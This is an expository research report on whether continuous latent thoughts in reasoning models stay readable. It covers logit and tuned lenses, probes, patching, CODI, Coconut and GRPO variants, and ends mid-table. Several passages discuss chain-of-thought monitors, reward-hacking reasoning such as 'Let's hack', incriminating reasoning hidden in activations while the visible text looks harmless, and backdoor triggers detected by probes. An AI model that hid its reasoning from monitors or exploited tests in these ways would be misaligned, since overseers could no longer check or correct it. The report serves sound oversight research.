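# Do continuous thoughts stay readable? Distillation from written reasoning compared with reinforcement learning

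## What continuous thoughts are and how they are read back into words

A continuous thought is a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, that a language model computes and then uses as its next input in place of a word of written reasoning. Most reasoning models write a chain of thought before answering, a series of intermediate steps in ordinary language that anyone with access can read. A model that reasons in continuous thoughts produces only numbers where those steps would be.

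Researchers train such models in two broad ways. In distillation, they use written reasoning from a dataset or a teacher model to guide the thoughts. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, they reward the model for a correct final answer and set no target for the thoughts that lead to it. One might reasonably expect distilled thoughts to stay close to language and thoughts trained with reinforcement learning to become less like it. Testing this requires a clear definition of what it means to read a vector, starting with how a language model turns vectors into words.

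### From a hidden state to a word, and around the loop

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up a learned vector for each token, called an embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds an update to the vector, computed partly from the vectors at earlier positions through an operation called attention. The vector at a position is called its hidden state. Unless stated otherwise, the term refers to the last layer's output, written $h_t$ for position $t$.

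To get a word out of $h_t$, the model multiplies it by an output matrix $W$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. That gives one score per token. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

$$p(\text{token } i) = \frac{e^{\,w_i \cdot h_t}}{\sum_j e^{\,w_j \cdot h_t}}, \quad \text{or in short } \mathrm{softmax}(Wh_t).$$

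The model picks a token, looks up its embedding, and starts again from the bottom layer. Picking a token discards a lot of the information in $h_t$. In the largest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model whose smallest version is still used in much of this research, $h_t$ holds 1,600 numbers, but only the identity of one token out of 50,257 returns to the bottom layer. Later positions can still attend to the vectors at this position, but attention only carries information from a layer to the layers above it. A result from the top layer can therefore reach the bottom layer only through the written token.

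Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", opens another route. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, removed both the pick and the lookup. After the question comes a marker that switches the model into latent mode, and from there each $h_t$ goes straight back in as the next input. The sequence of inputs runs

$$[\,e(x_1), \ldots, e(x_i),\; h_i,\; h_{i+1}, \ldots, h_{t-1}\,],$$

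with embeddings $e(x)$ up to the marker at position $i$ and bare hidden states after it. A second marker ends latent mode, and the model writes its answer as text. The network's final normalization step has already rescaled each hidden state, which keeps the numbers from growing too large as they go round. Hao and colleagues tried a small classifier that decided when to stop thinking, found that a constant number of thoughts did about as well, and used the constant: six for grade-school arithmetic problems. In latent mode the model makes no next-word prediction at all. A thought is, in their words, "not intended to be mapped back to language space", though they add that one can still compute $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh_t)$ to see what comes out.

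Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, compare Coconut with CODI, a later system that adds a small trained two-layer network to process each hidden state before feeding it back. The vector that a researcher decodes with $W$ is therefore not quite the vector that the next step receives. Both systems use hidden-state recurrence, and nothing in either design keeps the thought close to a word.

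Another family of methods builds the continuous thought out of words. *Soft Thinking* (2025) keeps the whole probability distribution instead of picking one token, as an ordinary model would, and feeds back the probability-weighted average of all the token embeddings, $\sum_i p_i\, e_i$. This average is called a vocabulary mixture or soft token. The method needs no extra training. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) defines the procedure formally and notes that keeping every token in the sum can add noise and takes extra computation. Latent mode ends when the most probable token is the end-of-thinking marker.

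A vocabulary mixture always lies in the convex hull of the embeddings, the region one reaches by averaging them. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) gives this as the intuitive reason why a model can process such inputs without having trained on them, but warns that not every point in the region is equally interpretable to the model. Mixtures also have a practical advantage for a reader, because the weights $p_i$ are available as soon as the model makes the mixture. Hidden-state recurrence provides no such weights, so a researcher has to construct any account of the thought in words afterwards.

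Whether that construction succeeds matters for oversight. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, argues that on a task with enough serial steps, a transformer has to use its written reasoning as working memory, and that by default humans can understand what it writes. A monitor, an automated system that reads the chain of thought, therefore has a chance of catching a plan before the model acts on it. Models that exploit flaws in their tests, for example, have written things like "Let's hack". The paper also cautions that incriminating reasoning may stay in the activations while the text looks harmless, that some harmful acts may need little reasoning, and that heavy outcome-based training may make even written reasoning less legible. It lists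 latent reasoning among the ways the opportunity to monitor could disappear, because the model would no longer have to write its reasoning down. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) splits what a monitor needs into legibility, whether a reader can follow the reasoning, and coverage, whether the visible reasoning is enough to arrive at the answer. A continuous thought offers neither before it is decoded. If a decoder could supply both, much of the loss would be recoverable.

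### Reading a thought through the model's own vocabulary

A continuous thought can be "readable" in three senses. The first, which this report calls language anchoring, is that the thought lines up with the model's own vocabulary, so the output matrix turns it into sensible words. The second is that a reader trained for the purpose can extract content from the thought, however that content is encoded. The third is that the model uses the content to reach its answer. A thought could be readable in any one of these senses and not in the others.

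The standard test of language anchoring is the logit lens: compute $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh)$ at the thought's position, exactly as if the model were about to write a word there, and list the words that come out on top. Take a vocabulary of two tokens, "30" and "40", whose rows in $W$ are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and a thought $h = (0.9, 0.1)$. The scores are

$$w_{30} \cdot h = 0.9, \qquad w_{40} \cdot h = 0.1.$$

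Since $e^{0.9} \approx 2.46$ and $e^{0.1} \approx 1.11$, the lens gives "30" a probability of $2.46 / 3.56 \approx 0.69$ and "40" the remaining $0.31$, so the thought reads as "30". The 30 and 40 come from a puzzle in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's paper. Carmen takes 10 minutes to solve a crossword and 5 to solve a sudoku. She solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus, which takes $10 \times 3 = 30$ minutes plus $5 \times 8 = 40$ minutes, for a total of 70.

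The lens's percentages can differ from the proportions of tokens in a thought. A vocabulary mixture of 90 percent "30" and 10 percent "40" would produce the same vector $(0.9, 0.1)$ if the model uses one matrix for input and output, as GPT-2 does, but the lens would still report 69 and 31 percent. Doubling the vector to $(1.8, 0.2)$ raises "30" to 83 percent without changing the order, so ranks are safer to compare. The lens also gives the same fifty-fifty reading for $(0.5, 0.5)$, which contains both numbers equally, and $(0, 0)$, which contains neither. If thoughts had a third coordinate in which both tokens had a zero, a model could store anything there without changing the scores. Real vocabularies are so large that almost every direction affects some token's score, but content can be spread over thousands of slight score changes without bringing any word into the top ten.

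It is just as easy to see meaning that isn't there. Softmax ranks the vocabulary for any vector, including noise, so a plausible top word is weak evidence without a baseline. Dilgren and Wiegreffe search the top words for the steps of a known solution, then run the same search for solutions to unrelated problems to see how often they would find matches by chance. A list of words also isn't a statement, so finding "30", "plus" and "40" in neighbouring lists does not establish that the model added anything.

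The lens was first used in 2020 to look into GPT-2's middle layers. It works there because each layer only adds to the running vector, which keeps it in roughly the same coordinates that $W$ uses. How closely the coordinates match depends on the model. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that in two other models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top word in more than half the layers was often just the input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, they found that the lens's average word frequencies differed from those of the model's real output by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, a small and a large Pythia model differ by only 0.0068 bits.

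Their remedy, the tuned lens, inserts a learned correction for each layer $\ell$ before the output matrix:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

Suppose a middle layer stores the toy thought with its two coordinates swapped, as $(0.1, 0.9)$. The logit lens wrongly decodes this as "40". A matrix $A$ that swaps the coordinates back restores "30". Belrose and colleagues fit $A$ and $b$ to match the model's own final output, without using the right answer, so the lens is unlikely to learn anything the model does not contain.

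Two features of continuous thoughts complicate the use of the tuned lens. First, the thought itself sits at the last layer, where the tuned lens is fitted to match the logit lens's own output and so has nothing to correct. It can only help with the earlier layers at a thought's position. Second, a lens fitted on ordinary text has learned to predict the next written word, but no written word comes next inside latent mode.

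The choice of lens also affects any claim about drift, meaning a fall in language anchoring during training. If training merely moves the thoughts into new coordinates, a lens fitted beforehand and held fixed will show a drop, while one refitted afterwards may show none. Belrose and colleagues found that a lens fitted on the base model LLAMA 13B carried over well to Vicuna, a chat model made from it, with a penalty of at most 0.3 bits per byte. That is encouraging for before-and-after comparisons, but reinforcement learning on the thoughts themselves may change the model more than chat training on text does.

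### Extracting content with a trained reader

A probe gives up on the vocabulary and asks about one property at a time. The researcher collects hidden states, labels each with the property of interest, and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the vector. Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, does this to continuous thoughts, with a separate classifier for each thought position:

$$p(\text{armed} \mid z_\ell) = \sigma(w_\ell \cdot z_\ell + b_\ell),$$

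where $z_\ell$ is the thought at position $\ell$, $\sigma$ squashes the score into a probability, and "armed" means that a planted trigger has set the model reasoning towards harm. Nobody has to translate the thought into words. The price is that somebody has to think of the property beforehand and have labels for it, so a probe is no help with content that nobody suspected.

High probe accuracy can also mislead, for reasons that Belinkov (2021) reviews in *Probing Classifiers*. Classifiers extract a good deal even from networks with random weights, so raw accuracy is hard to interpret. A flexible probe can memorize its training data. One check is to retrain the probe on shuffled labels and report only how much more accurate it is on the real ones. This margin tends to be large for linear probes and small for more complex ones. In arithmetic, a strong enough probe trained to output "70" could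 find 30 and 40 in a thought and add them itself. Belinkov also describes an experiment in which probes recovered a property that the model did not need for its task.

Learned translators aim to give open-ended descriptions of a vector. They feed it into a language model, often a copy of the one under study, which then answers a question about it in text. Some methods, such as Patchscopes, use a copy with no further training, while others fine-tune the translator on questions and answers about activations. The answers are fluent, which can make it hard to tell whether their content came from the vector. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) used the kind of task on which earlier papers had tested translators, such as naming a country's currency from the activations of a sentence about that country. It then gave the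 same questions to the same model with the plain input text instead of the activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, the fine-tuned translator and the model without activations both averaged 64 percent. With Ministral 8B, the translator averaged 61 percent and the model without activations 68 percent. When Li and colleagues arranged for the translator to know facts that the model under study did not, the translator often supplied those facts from its own knowledge.

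This is a serious confound for continuous thoughts, because a thought may well retain the numbers in the question. A translator that can recover those numbers and do grade-school arithmetic could write a tidy derivation unrelated to how the model under study worked.

Natural language autoencoders are meant to keep the translation accurate by testing whether it can be reversed. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) sets out, one model turns the vector into an English description, and a second has to rebuild the vector from the description alone. A good reconstruction shows that the text carries information about this particular vector, but the text could identify the vector without describing it, as a serial number would. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites work by Chalnev in which the descriptions picked out the right activation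 from 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time, yet simple linear probes classified the same activations better.

Researchers can also use the model itself to read its continuous thoughts, without a second network. Hao and colleagues ended latent mode early, after a chosen number of thoughts, and had Coconut write the remaining steps in words. They then computed the probability of each possible next step. These probabilities show where the model would go next if it had to switch to words, which may not match what the thought contains.

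### Testing whether the model uses the content

These readers don't change the model's computation, so they can't establish that the answer depends on what they decode. Researchers test that by intervening, for example with activation patching. They run the model on one input, save a hidden state, and use it to replace the corresponding hidden state in a run on a slightly different input. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates this with "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". If the second prompt yields "Paris" when the state saved from the first is patched in, that state is enough to account for the difference between the two answers.

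A researcher can do the same with Carmen's puzzle. If she has 2 crosswords instead of 3, the answer drops from 70 to 60. The researcher saves the thought that reads as "30" in the original run and writes it over its counterpart in the altered run. If the answer shifts from 60 back to 70, that is evidence that the thought carries the crossword total and that later steps use it. The result is interpretable because the two problems differ in only one number.

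The direction of the swap determines what it tests. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish putting a good state into a spoiled run, which tests whether the state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, from putting a spoiled state into a good run, which tests whether the good one was necessary. Neither result implies the other. If two components can each do the job alone, spoiling one changes nothing, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that it plays no role. This mistake seems especially likely with continuous thoughts, because the model can still attend to the question. If its "30" is spoiled, it can perhaps attend back to the crosswords and compute the number again.

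Ablation is a blunter method that replaces the state with zeros, or with its average over a dataset, and checks whether performance falls. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer patching, partly because zero has no special meaning in a network and an ablated state may be unlike any the model has processed before, so a wrong answer could reflect the unfamiliar state more than the missing content. A gentler version for continuous thoughts is to insert the end marker early and see whether the answer changes. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found logic problems on which the answer hardly ever changed, and argue that researchers should show that a task needs continuous thoughts before interpreting them.

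A successful swap doesn't show that the model uses what the lens displays. The swap moves the whole vector, and the part that drives the answer may not be the part that the lens displayed as "30". Testing this requires a narrower intervention that changes $(0.9, 0.1)$ to $(0.1, 0.9)$ and leaves every other coordinate alone. Belrose and colleagues ran a similar test on their own lens, erasing one direction at a time from a middle layer of Pythia 410M. The directions that most affected the lens's output were largely those that most affected the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89. But that model was processing ordinary text and predicting a word at every position, so the match between what a lens displays and what the model uses has to be tested separately for continuous thoughts.

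## What each training objective asks of a continuous thought

When a model learns to reason in writing, every token of the reasoning has its own target. If the training text has "30" at some position, the loss includes $-\log p(\text{30})$, and the gradient moves the hidden state behind that prediction towards the row of $W$ for "30". Hidden states line up with words because training compares them with words at each position. A continuous thought has no target in the training text. In both distillation and reinforcement learning, its training signal comes mostly from the text that the model writes after it.

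### The latent curriculum, stage by stage

Hao and colleagues first train Coconut to write full solutions. They then replace the written steps with continuous thoughts, starting from the front and removing one more step at each stage, with a fixed number $c$ of thoughts per step. Carmen's puzzle has three steps, so with $c = 2$ the stages look like this:

| Stage | What follows the question | Text that the loss covers |
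|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70, answer 70 | All three steps and the answer |
| 1 | 2 thoughts, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70, answer 70 | The last two steps and the answer |
| 2 | 4 thoughts, 30 + 40 = 70, answer 70 | The last step and the answer |
| 3 | 6 thoughts, answer 70 | The answer |

At stage $k$, with question $Q$ and thoughts $z_1, \ldots, z_{kc}$, the loss is

$$L_k = -\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{remaining text}} \log p(x_t \mid Q, z_1, \ldots, z_{kc}, x_{<t}).$$

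The loss uses the continuous thoughts only as context for predicting the text, and no term compares a thought with the step it replaced. The thoughts still receive a gradient because each one is a differentiable function of the weights and the previous thought, so the gradient from an error in predicting a later word passes back through the whole chain.

In stage 1, the model has to write "30 + 40 = 70" without having written "10 × 3 = 30". It would help if the two thoughts encoded the 30 in a form the model can later turn into a word. But the model produces that word at a later position, after more layers of processing, so the 30 need not be readable from the thought itself using $W$. The model could also ignore the thoughts and multiply 10 by 3 again from the question. By stage 3, training no longer requires a 30 at all, and any thoughts that lead to "70" do equally well. On ProsQA, a logic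 task, Hao and colleagues spend five epochs (passes through the data) on each stage and then stay in the last one until epoch 50. For much of that training the answer is the only target, which makes it close to outcome-based training.

Hao and colleagues say that this loss pushes a thought only to help predict what comes next, not to compress the removed step. Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, say that it encourages thoughts to behave like the removed tokens. The formula supports the first description, but the second may still be a fair guess about the outcome, since the content of a removed step is often the most useful thing for predicting the next one. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, a study of models that reason about images, warn that the model can memorize the text that follows and learn little in the thoughts.

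### CODI matches one position near the answer

CODI drops the stages and trains one model on two tasks at once. As teacher, the model reads the question and learns to write the reasoning and the answer in words. As student, it reads the same question, produces six continuous thoughts, and learns to write only the answer. A third term links the two:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{teacher}} + \beta L_{\text{student}} + \gamma L_{\text{KD}}.$$

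The first two terms are ordinary next-word losses, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the weights. The distillation term compares the hidden states of teacher and student at a single token, the colon in "The answer is:", in each of the model's $M$ layers:

$$L_{\text{KD}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{l=1}^{M} \left|\,\mathrm{sg}[h^{l}_{\text{teacher}}] - h^{l}_{\text{student}}\right|.$$

The bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between the two vectors. The operator $\mathrm{sg}$, for "stop gradient", treats the teacher's vector as a constant, so this term moves the student towards the teacher. Shen and colleagues also divide each layer's values by the spread of the teacher's values in the batch, because some layers have much larger activations than others.

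They chose the colon because the model computes the answer from there, and attention at that position can gather information from all the reasoning before it. They derive an approximation in which written reasoning adds a shift to the colon's hidden state:

$$h^{l}_{\text{with reasoning}} \approx h^{l}_{\text{without reasoning}} + \text{shift}.$$

The student has to produce the same shift with six continuous thoughts. Shen and colleagues also delete the last reasoning step from the teacher's text. If the text still included "30 + 40 = 70", the teacher could copy the 70 to the colon, and the target would contain the result but little information about how to reach it.

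This target is detailed, amounting to 9,216 numbers per problem in the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers of 768 numbers each. But it constrains the combined effect of the thoughts, not what each one holds. One thought could hold the 30 and another the 40, or all six could hold part of each. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that CODI "lacks exact imitation targets for continuous thoughts", and suggest that this is why it overfits less than a model trained on written reasoning.

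A loss at a later token can also fall without any improvement in the thoughts, because the gradient changes every weight that affects that token. Monet has a similar loss but lets its gradient reach the weights only through the thoughts. When Wang and colleagues removed that restriction, accuracy on V*, a visual search benchmark, fell from 82.2 to 46.1 percent. Accuracy also fell on three other benchmarks and rose on one. CODI's loss as written has no such restriction.

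Monet also gives each individual thought its own target. In one training stage, the model produces thoughts that can attend to a helpful extra image, such as a close-up of part of the scene. In the next stage, a model without that image learns to reproduce those thoughts, with a loss of one minus the cosine similarity between its thoughts and the earlier ones in every layer. Each target is an exact vector from the earlier stage, but it isn't paired with a word.

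### What GRPO computes

The usual algorithm for outcome-based reinforcement learning is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, a study of latent reasoning in chess, sets it out in full. The model makes $G$ attempts at the same problem, a program gives each attempt $i$ a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm converts the rewards into advantages:

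$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}.$$

Suppose the model makes four attempts at Carmen's puzzle and one reaches the correct answer, 70. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct attempt gets an advantage of $0.75 / 0.43 = 1.73$, and each wrong one gets $-0.58$. Every token in an attempt receives the same advantage, whether or not that token contributed to the result.

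The update then makes the tokens of good attempts more probable and those of bad attempts less probable. It measures the change with a ratio between the new model and the old one that made the attempts:

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(o_{i,t})}{p_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t})},$$

where $o_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of attempt $i$, and $p_{\text{new}}$ and $p_{\text{old}}$ are the probabilities that the two models give it after the question and the earlier tokens. If a token's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.55, the ratio is 1.1. The full objective, which training maximizes, is

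$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\min\!\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{new}} \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}).$$

The clip removes the incentive to change a token's probability by much in a single round. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, raising a good token's ratio above 1.2 does not increase the objective any further. The last term penalizes the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the starting checkpoint.

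GRPO relies on the ratio of each action's probability under the new model to its probability under the old one. This ratio is useless for a continuous thought because the model computes the thought deterministically. Given a question, the old model might produce $(0.9, 0.1)$ every time. After an update, the new model might produce $(0.89, 0.11)$ every time, so the old thought's probability under the new model is zero even though the change is tiny. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason GRPO is undefined at thought positions.

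Jung (2026), in *Dropout-GRPO*, points out another difficulty with determinism. If the thoughts never vary and the model picks its answer with little randomness, all $G$ attempts are the same. Every reward then equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing.

### Three routes from the reward to the thoughts

Papers that report "reinforcement learning on latent reasoning" may use any of three quite different training updates, and the choice affects how strongly the reward influences a continuous thought.

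One option is to apply GRPO to the text without passing gradients back into the thoughts. Switch, the system that Yang and colleagues built, alternates between written text and blocks of thoughts, and computes GRPO's probability ratio only at text positions. According to the abstract, the optimizer propagates gradients through the recurrent latent computation. But the algorithm in the appendix saves memory by running every block of thoughts with gradient tracking off and passing the stored results to the text. The limitations section matches the appendix, and Yang and colleagues conclude there that the thoughts were shaped mainly by the earlier curriculum. A text-only update doesn't estimate how a different thought would have changed the answer. The thoughts can still change as a side effect, because the same weights compute thoughts and text.

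Jung lets the gradient continue through the thoughts. The ratio still covers only the answer tokens, but their probability depends on the last thought, which depends on the one before it, and so on back to the question. If $h_t = f_\theta(h_{t-1})$ is one step of the recurrence, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial f_\theta}{\partial \theta}\bigg|_{h_{t-1}} + \frac{\partial f_\theta}{\partial h}\bigg|_{h_{t-1}}\frac{\partial h_{t-1}}{\partial \theta}.$$

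The first term is the direct effect of the weights on this thought, and the second is their effect through the previous one. The gradient can be computed without assigning a probability to any thought. To make the attempts differ, Jung uses dropout, which switches off a random subset of the network's units. Each attempt uses one random pattern for all its thoughts, and the update reuses that pattern, so the ratio starts at exactly 1. On GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, this raised Coconut's accuracy from 27.29 to 29.01 percent. The gradient takes the same path in the last stage of the latent curriculum. The main difference is that the curriculum raises the probability of a given correct answer, while GRPO raises or lowers the probability of answers the model sampled.

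The remaining route gives thoughts a probability by treating them as random. Wang and colleagues model each thought from an attempt as a draw from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) centred on the thought that the updated model would produce in the same place. The ratio for a thought becomes

$$\rho = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\lVert h^{\text{old}} - h^{\theta}\rVert^2\right),$$

with a width $\sigma$ that the researchers choose. If the old thought was $(0.9, 0.1)$ and the updated model produces $(0.8, 0.2)$, the squared distance is 0.02, and with $\sigma = 0.1$ the ratio is $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$. When the attempt earned a positive advantage, the update pulls the new thought back towards the old one. When the advantage was negative, it pushes the new thought away. Over the supervised version of Monet, this method improved accuracy on all five benchmarks, while ordinary GRPO improved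 it on three and reduced it on two.

The ratio in this formula can't exceed 1, and its gradient is zero at the old thought. Unless the attempts contain added noise, the term therefore has no effect until another part of the update moves the thought. After a successful attempt, the term then pulls the thought back toward its old position. This limits drift equally whether or not the old thought was readable.

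Researchers can also randomize vocabulary mixtures by adding noise to the token scores. *Latent-GRPO* (2026) warns that reinforcing several correct attempts at once can push the model toward the average of their thoughts, which may not be a good thought itself. If one correct attempt used $(0.9, 0.1)$ and another used $(0.1, 0.9)$, the average is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which might continue neither line of reasoning.

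### The rotation argument

No reward in these methods depends on whether a thought resembles a word. This suggests a simple argument for expecting thoughts to drift away from language. Take the thought $h = (0.9, 0.1)$, which the logit lens reads as "30", and rotate it by 90 degrees:

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Rh = (-0.1,\ 0.9).$$

If the next step starts by multiplying the thought by a weight matrix $U$, replacing $U$ with $UR^{-1}$ gives $UR^{-1}Rh = Uh$, the same result as before. Every later computation is unchanged, including the answer and the reward. But the lens still uses the old $W$, so it now gives "30" a score of $-0.1$ and "40" a score of $0.9$, and assigns "40" a probability of 0.73. The same is true of any matrix that has an inverse, so infinitely many ways of encoding the thoughts earn the same reward, and in most of them the lens would show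 nonsense.

This argument concerns what the reward permits and doesn't show that any training run has produced such a rotation. Even if one did, the rotation would weaken only language anchoring, because a refitted linear reader could undo it and patching would work as before.

Seddik and Fard (2026), in *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, prove something close to it. They define four properties that thoughts need in order to stand in for written reasoning, including minimality (a thought keeps only what the output requires) and stability (roughly, it doesn't depend on how an answer is worded). They show that multiplying all thoughts by an invertible matrix preserves these two properties, as long as the model's outputs stay the same. They also show that if two coordinates of the thoughts are swapped without adapting the rest of the model, a thought no longer substitutes for its text. In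 the example, the model would carry on with 40 where it needed 30. Their definition deliberately leaves out interpretability, which they regard as a property of the observer. Neither proof deals with reinforcement learning or the logit lens.

Other versions of the argument are looser. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) calls the latent channel "only weakly constrained", but the problem it describes is that errors build up and thoughts collapse into one another, not that they settle into new coordinates. A forum post, *worries about latent reasoning in llms*, suggests that readable text is surely not the most efficient way to express thoughts. If that is right, a model gains something by moving away from language, whereas the rotation argument implies only that it loses nothing.

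The distinction matters because gradient descent doesn't move a model just because it could move for free. Let $\varphi$ be the angle of rotation and $\theta(\varphi)$ the weights of the correspondingly adjusted model. The expected reward $J$ is the same at every angle, so

$$\frac{d}{d\varphi}J(\theta(\varphi)) = \nabla J \cdot \frac{d\theta}{d\varphi} = 0.$$

The gradient has no component in the direction of the rotation. This is true for each problem separately, so random sampling of problems doesn't cause rotation either. Real optimizers can still cause some wandering because they take finite steps and often rescale each weight's gradient. But steady drift needs another cause, such as an advantage to using a less verbal code, or side effects of other changes that raise the reward.

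The argument also applies to distillation. In the latent curriculum, the rotated model gives the remaining text exactly the same probabilities, so the loss stays the same at every stage. In CODI, the teacher's task involves no thoughts, and the rotation doesn't change the student's answer or its hidden states at the colon, so all three loss terms stay the same. The rotation would change the loss only if the loss included a target for the thoughts themselves, as Monet's does. The cosine similarity between $(0.9, 0.1)$ and $(-0.1, 0.9)$ is zero, so Monet's loss for that thought would jump from 0 to 1. This symmetry therefore can't support the usual contrast, in which distillation ties thoughts to words and reinforcement learning doesn't. If the two differ, it must be because other parts of the training constrain the thoughts more in one case than in the other.

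### What could hold thoughts in place

The most obvious restraint on rotating thoughts is that they share weights with words. In Coconut, a thought enters the bottom layer as a word's embedding does, and the same $U$ processes both. If $U$ becomes $UR^{-1}$, the model processes the word "30", with embedding $(1, 0)$, as if it were $(0, -1)$, and loses its ability to read the question. It could avoid this by rotating all the word embeddings as well. But if the model uses one matrix for input and output, this also rotates the rows of $W$. The row for "30" becomes $(0, 1)$, and the lens decodes the rotated thought as "30" again. Anchoring then falls only if thoughts rotate relative to words, which damages text processing.

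This settles the question in a two-dimensional toy example, but a real model has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and thoughts could move into directions that words hardly use. The markers around latent mode also let the model process thoughts and text differently. CODI makes the recoding even easier because its small extra network processes only thoughts, so it could undo a rotation without affecting the text. The top layers would still have to use the same weights to produce rotated vectors at thought positions and normal ones at text positions.

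Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, offer some evidence on how well shared weights work as an anchor. They studied Coconut-style models trained without reinforcement learning, using a loss that covered only visible text. On their measure of accuracy from latent reasoning, models with a single matrix for input and output did much better than models with separate matrices, with a ratio of 2.97 against 1.15. They argue that sharing the matrix makes feeding back a hidden state resemble writing a word and reading it in again. But their readability results are mixed. The output matrix's top word matched the corresponding written step 38 percent of the time, which is better than chance but far from a transcript. A learned linear map raised the thoughts' cosine similarity to the hidden states of the written steps by 0.61, though part of that gain may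 come from the map learning what an average written step looks like. Even so, the thoughts seem to have been encoded in partly different coordinates from written reasoning, although training involved no reward.

CODI's teacher task probably strengthens the link that shared weights create between continuous thoughts and written words. Throughout training, the model writes steps like "10 × 3 = 30" with the same layers that produce its thoughts, so those layers maintain a direction that represents "30". Reusing that direction is probably easier than learning a new one, although no term in the loss requires it. Training that rewards only final answers doesn't give the model this practice unless it also writes some of its reasoning.

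Reinforcement learning, by contrast, rarely starts from scratch. Yang et al. and Jung both begin with models that had already been through a latent curriculum, so they start with whatever anchoring it provided. The reward also provides little information, with one number per attempt where CODI supplies thousands. The updates are often small too. Switch used a learning rate of one millionth, and its reported checkpoint comes after 800 steps. A short run may leave the thoughts mostly unchanged, which would be weak evidence about a run a hundred times longer.

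The KL penalty constrains the thoughts only indirectly, by discouraging changes that would spoil the text. It compares output probabilities, and the rotated model has exactly the same outputs, so the penalty for the rotation is zero. Jung applies the penalty to the answer tokens and reduces its weight along with the learning rate, specifically so that the model can keep moving away from the reference. Yang and colleagues apply it to text positions and measure the distance from the model that made the latest attempts, not from the starting checkpoint. This limits how fast the model changes but not how far. To protect language anchoring directly, researchers would have to apply the output matrix to the thoughts as well and penalize changes in the result.

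### What each view predicts

If outcome-based training weakens the link between continuous thoughts and language, a lens fixed before training should decode the thoughts less accurately as training continues. The decline should be larger when the reward's gradient runs through the recurrence than when it stops at the text. It should also be larger than in a control run that continues with the distillation loss for the same number of updates, since any further training might shift the thoughts. If the thoughts have only changed coordinates, refitting a linear reader should fully reverse the decline.

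Someone who thinks language is an inefficient medium should also expect accuracy to rise as anchoring falls, because the new code would do something the old one could not. A linear reader might then recover only part of the content, even after refitting.

If the restraints hold, readings should be nearly the same before and after reinforcement learning, and differences between models should come from how each first learned latent reasoning. Drift should appear when researchers remove the restraints, for example by giving the model separate input and output matrices, dropping the KL penalty, training for much longer, or starting from a model that never learned from written reasoning.

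The model may also make little use of its thoughts, as Kshirsagar concludes about the chess model. The reward would then not constrain their content, and the lens reading could change without affecting the answers. In that case, replacing the thoughts with ones from an unrelated problem should leave the answers unchanged, both before and after reinforcement learning.

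## Vocabulary readouts of self-distilled models

CODI should be a favourable case for language anchoring, because the weights that produce its thoughts are also trained throughout to write out reasoning. On short arithmetic problems, the logit lens reveals intermediate results at regular positions in these thoughts. Moving such a result into another problem sometimes changes the answer as expected. The lens reveals less on longer chains, and in some of these cases the model seems to no longer work step by step.

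### Intermediate results in alternate thoughts

Shen and colleagues trained CODI mainly on an enlarged version of GSM8K with about 385,000 problems, whose written solutions are bare equations. In one of their examples, Walt walks 4 miles on Monday and 6 times as many on Tuesday. His total from Monday to Wednesday is 41 miles, and the question is how far he walked on Wednesday. The solution has three steps: 4 × 6 = 24, 4 + 24 = 28, and 41 − 28 = 13. The logit lens gives these readings for a model with six thoughts:

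| Position | Top word | Other words in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 24 | 24, 16, 26, 21 |
| Thought 1 | ! | punctuation |
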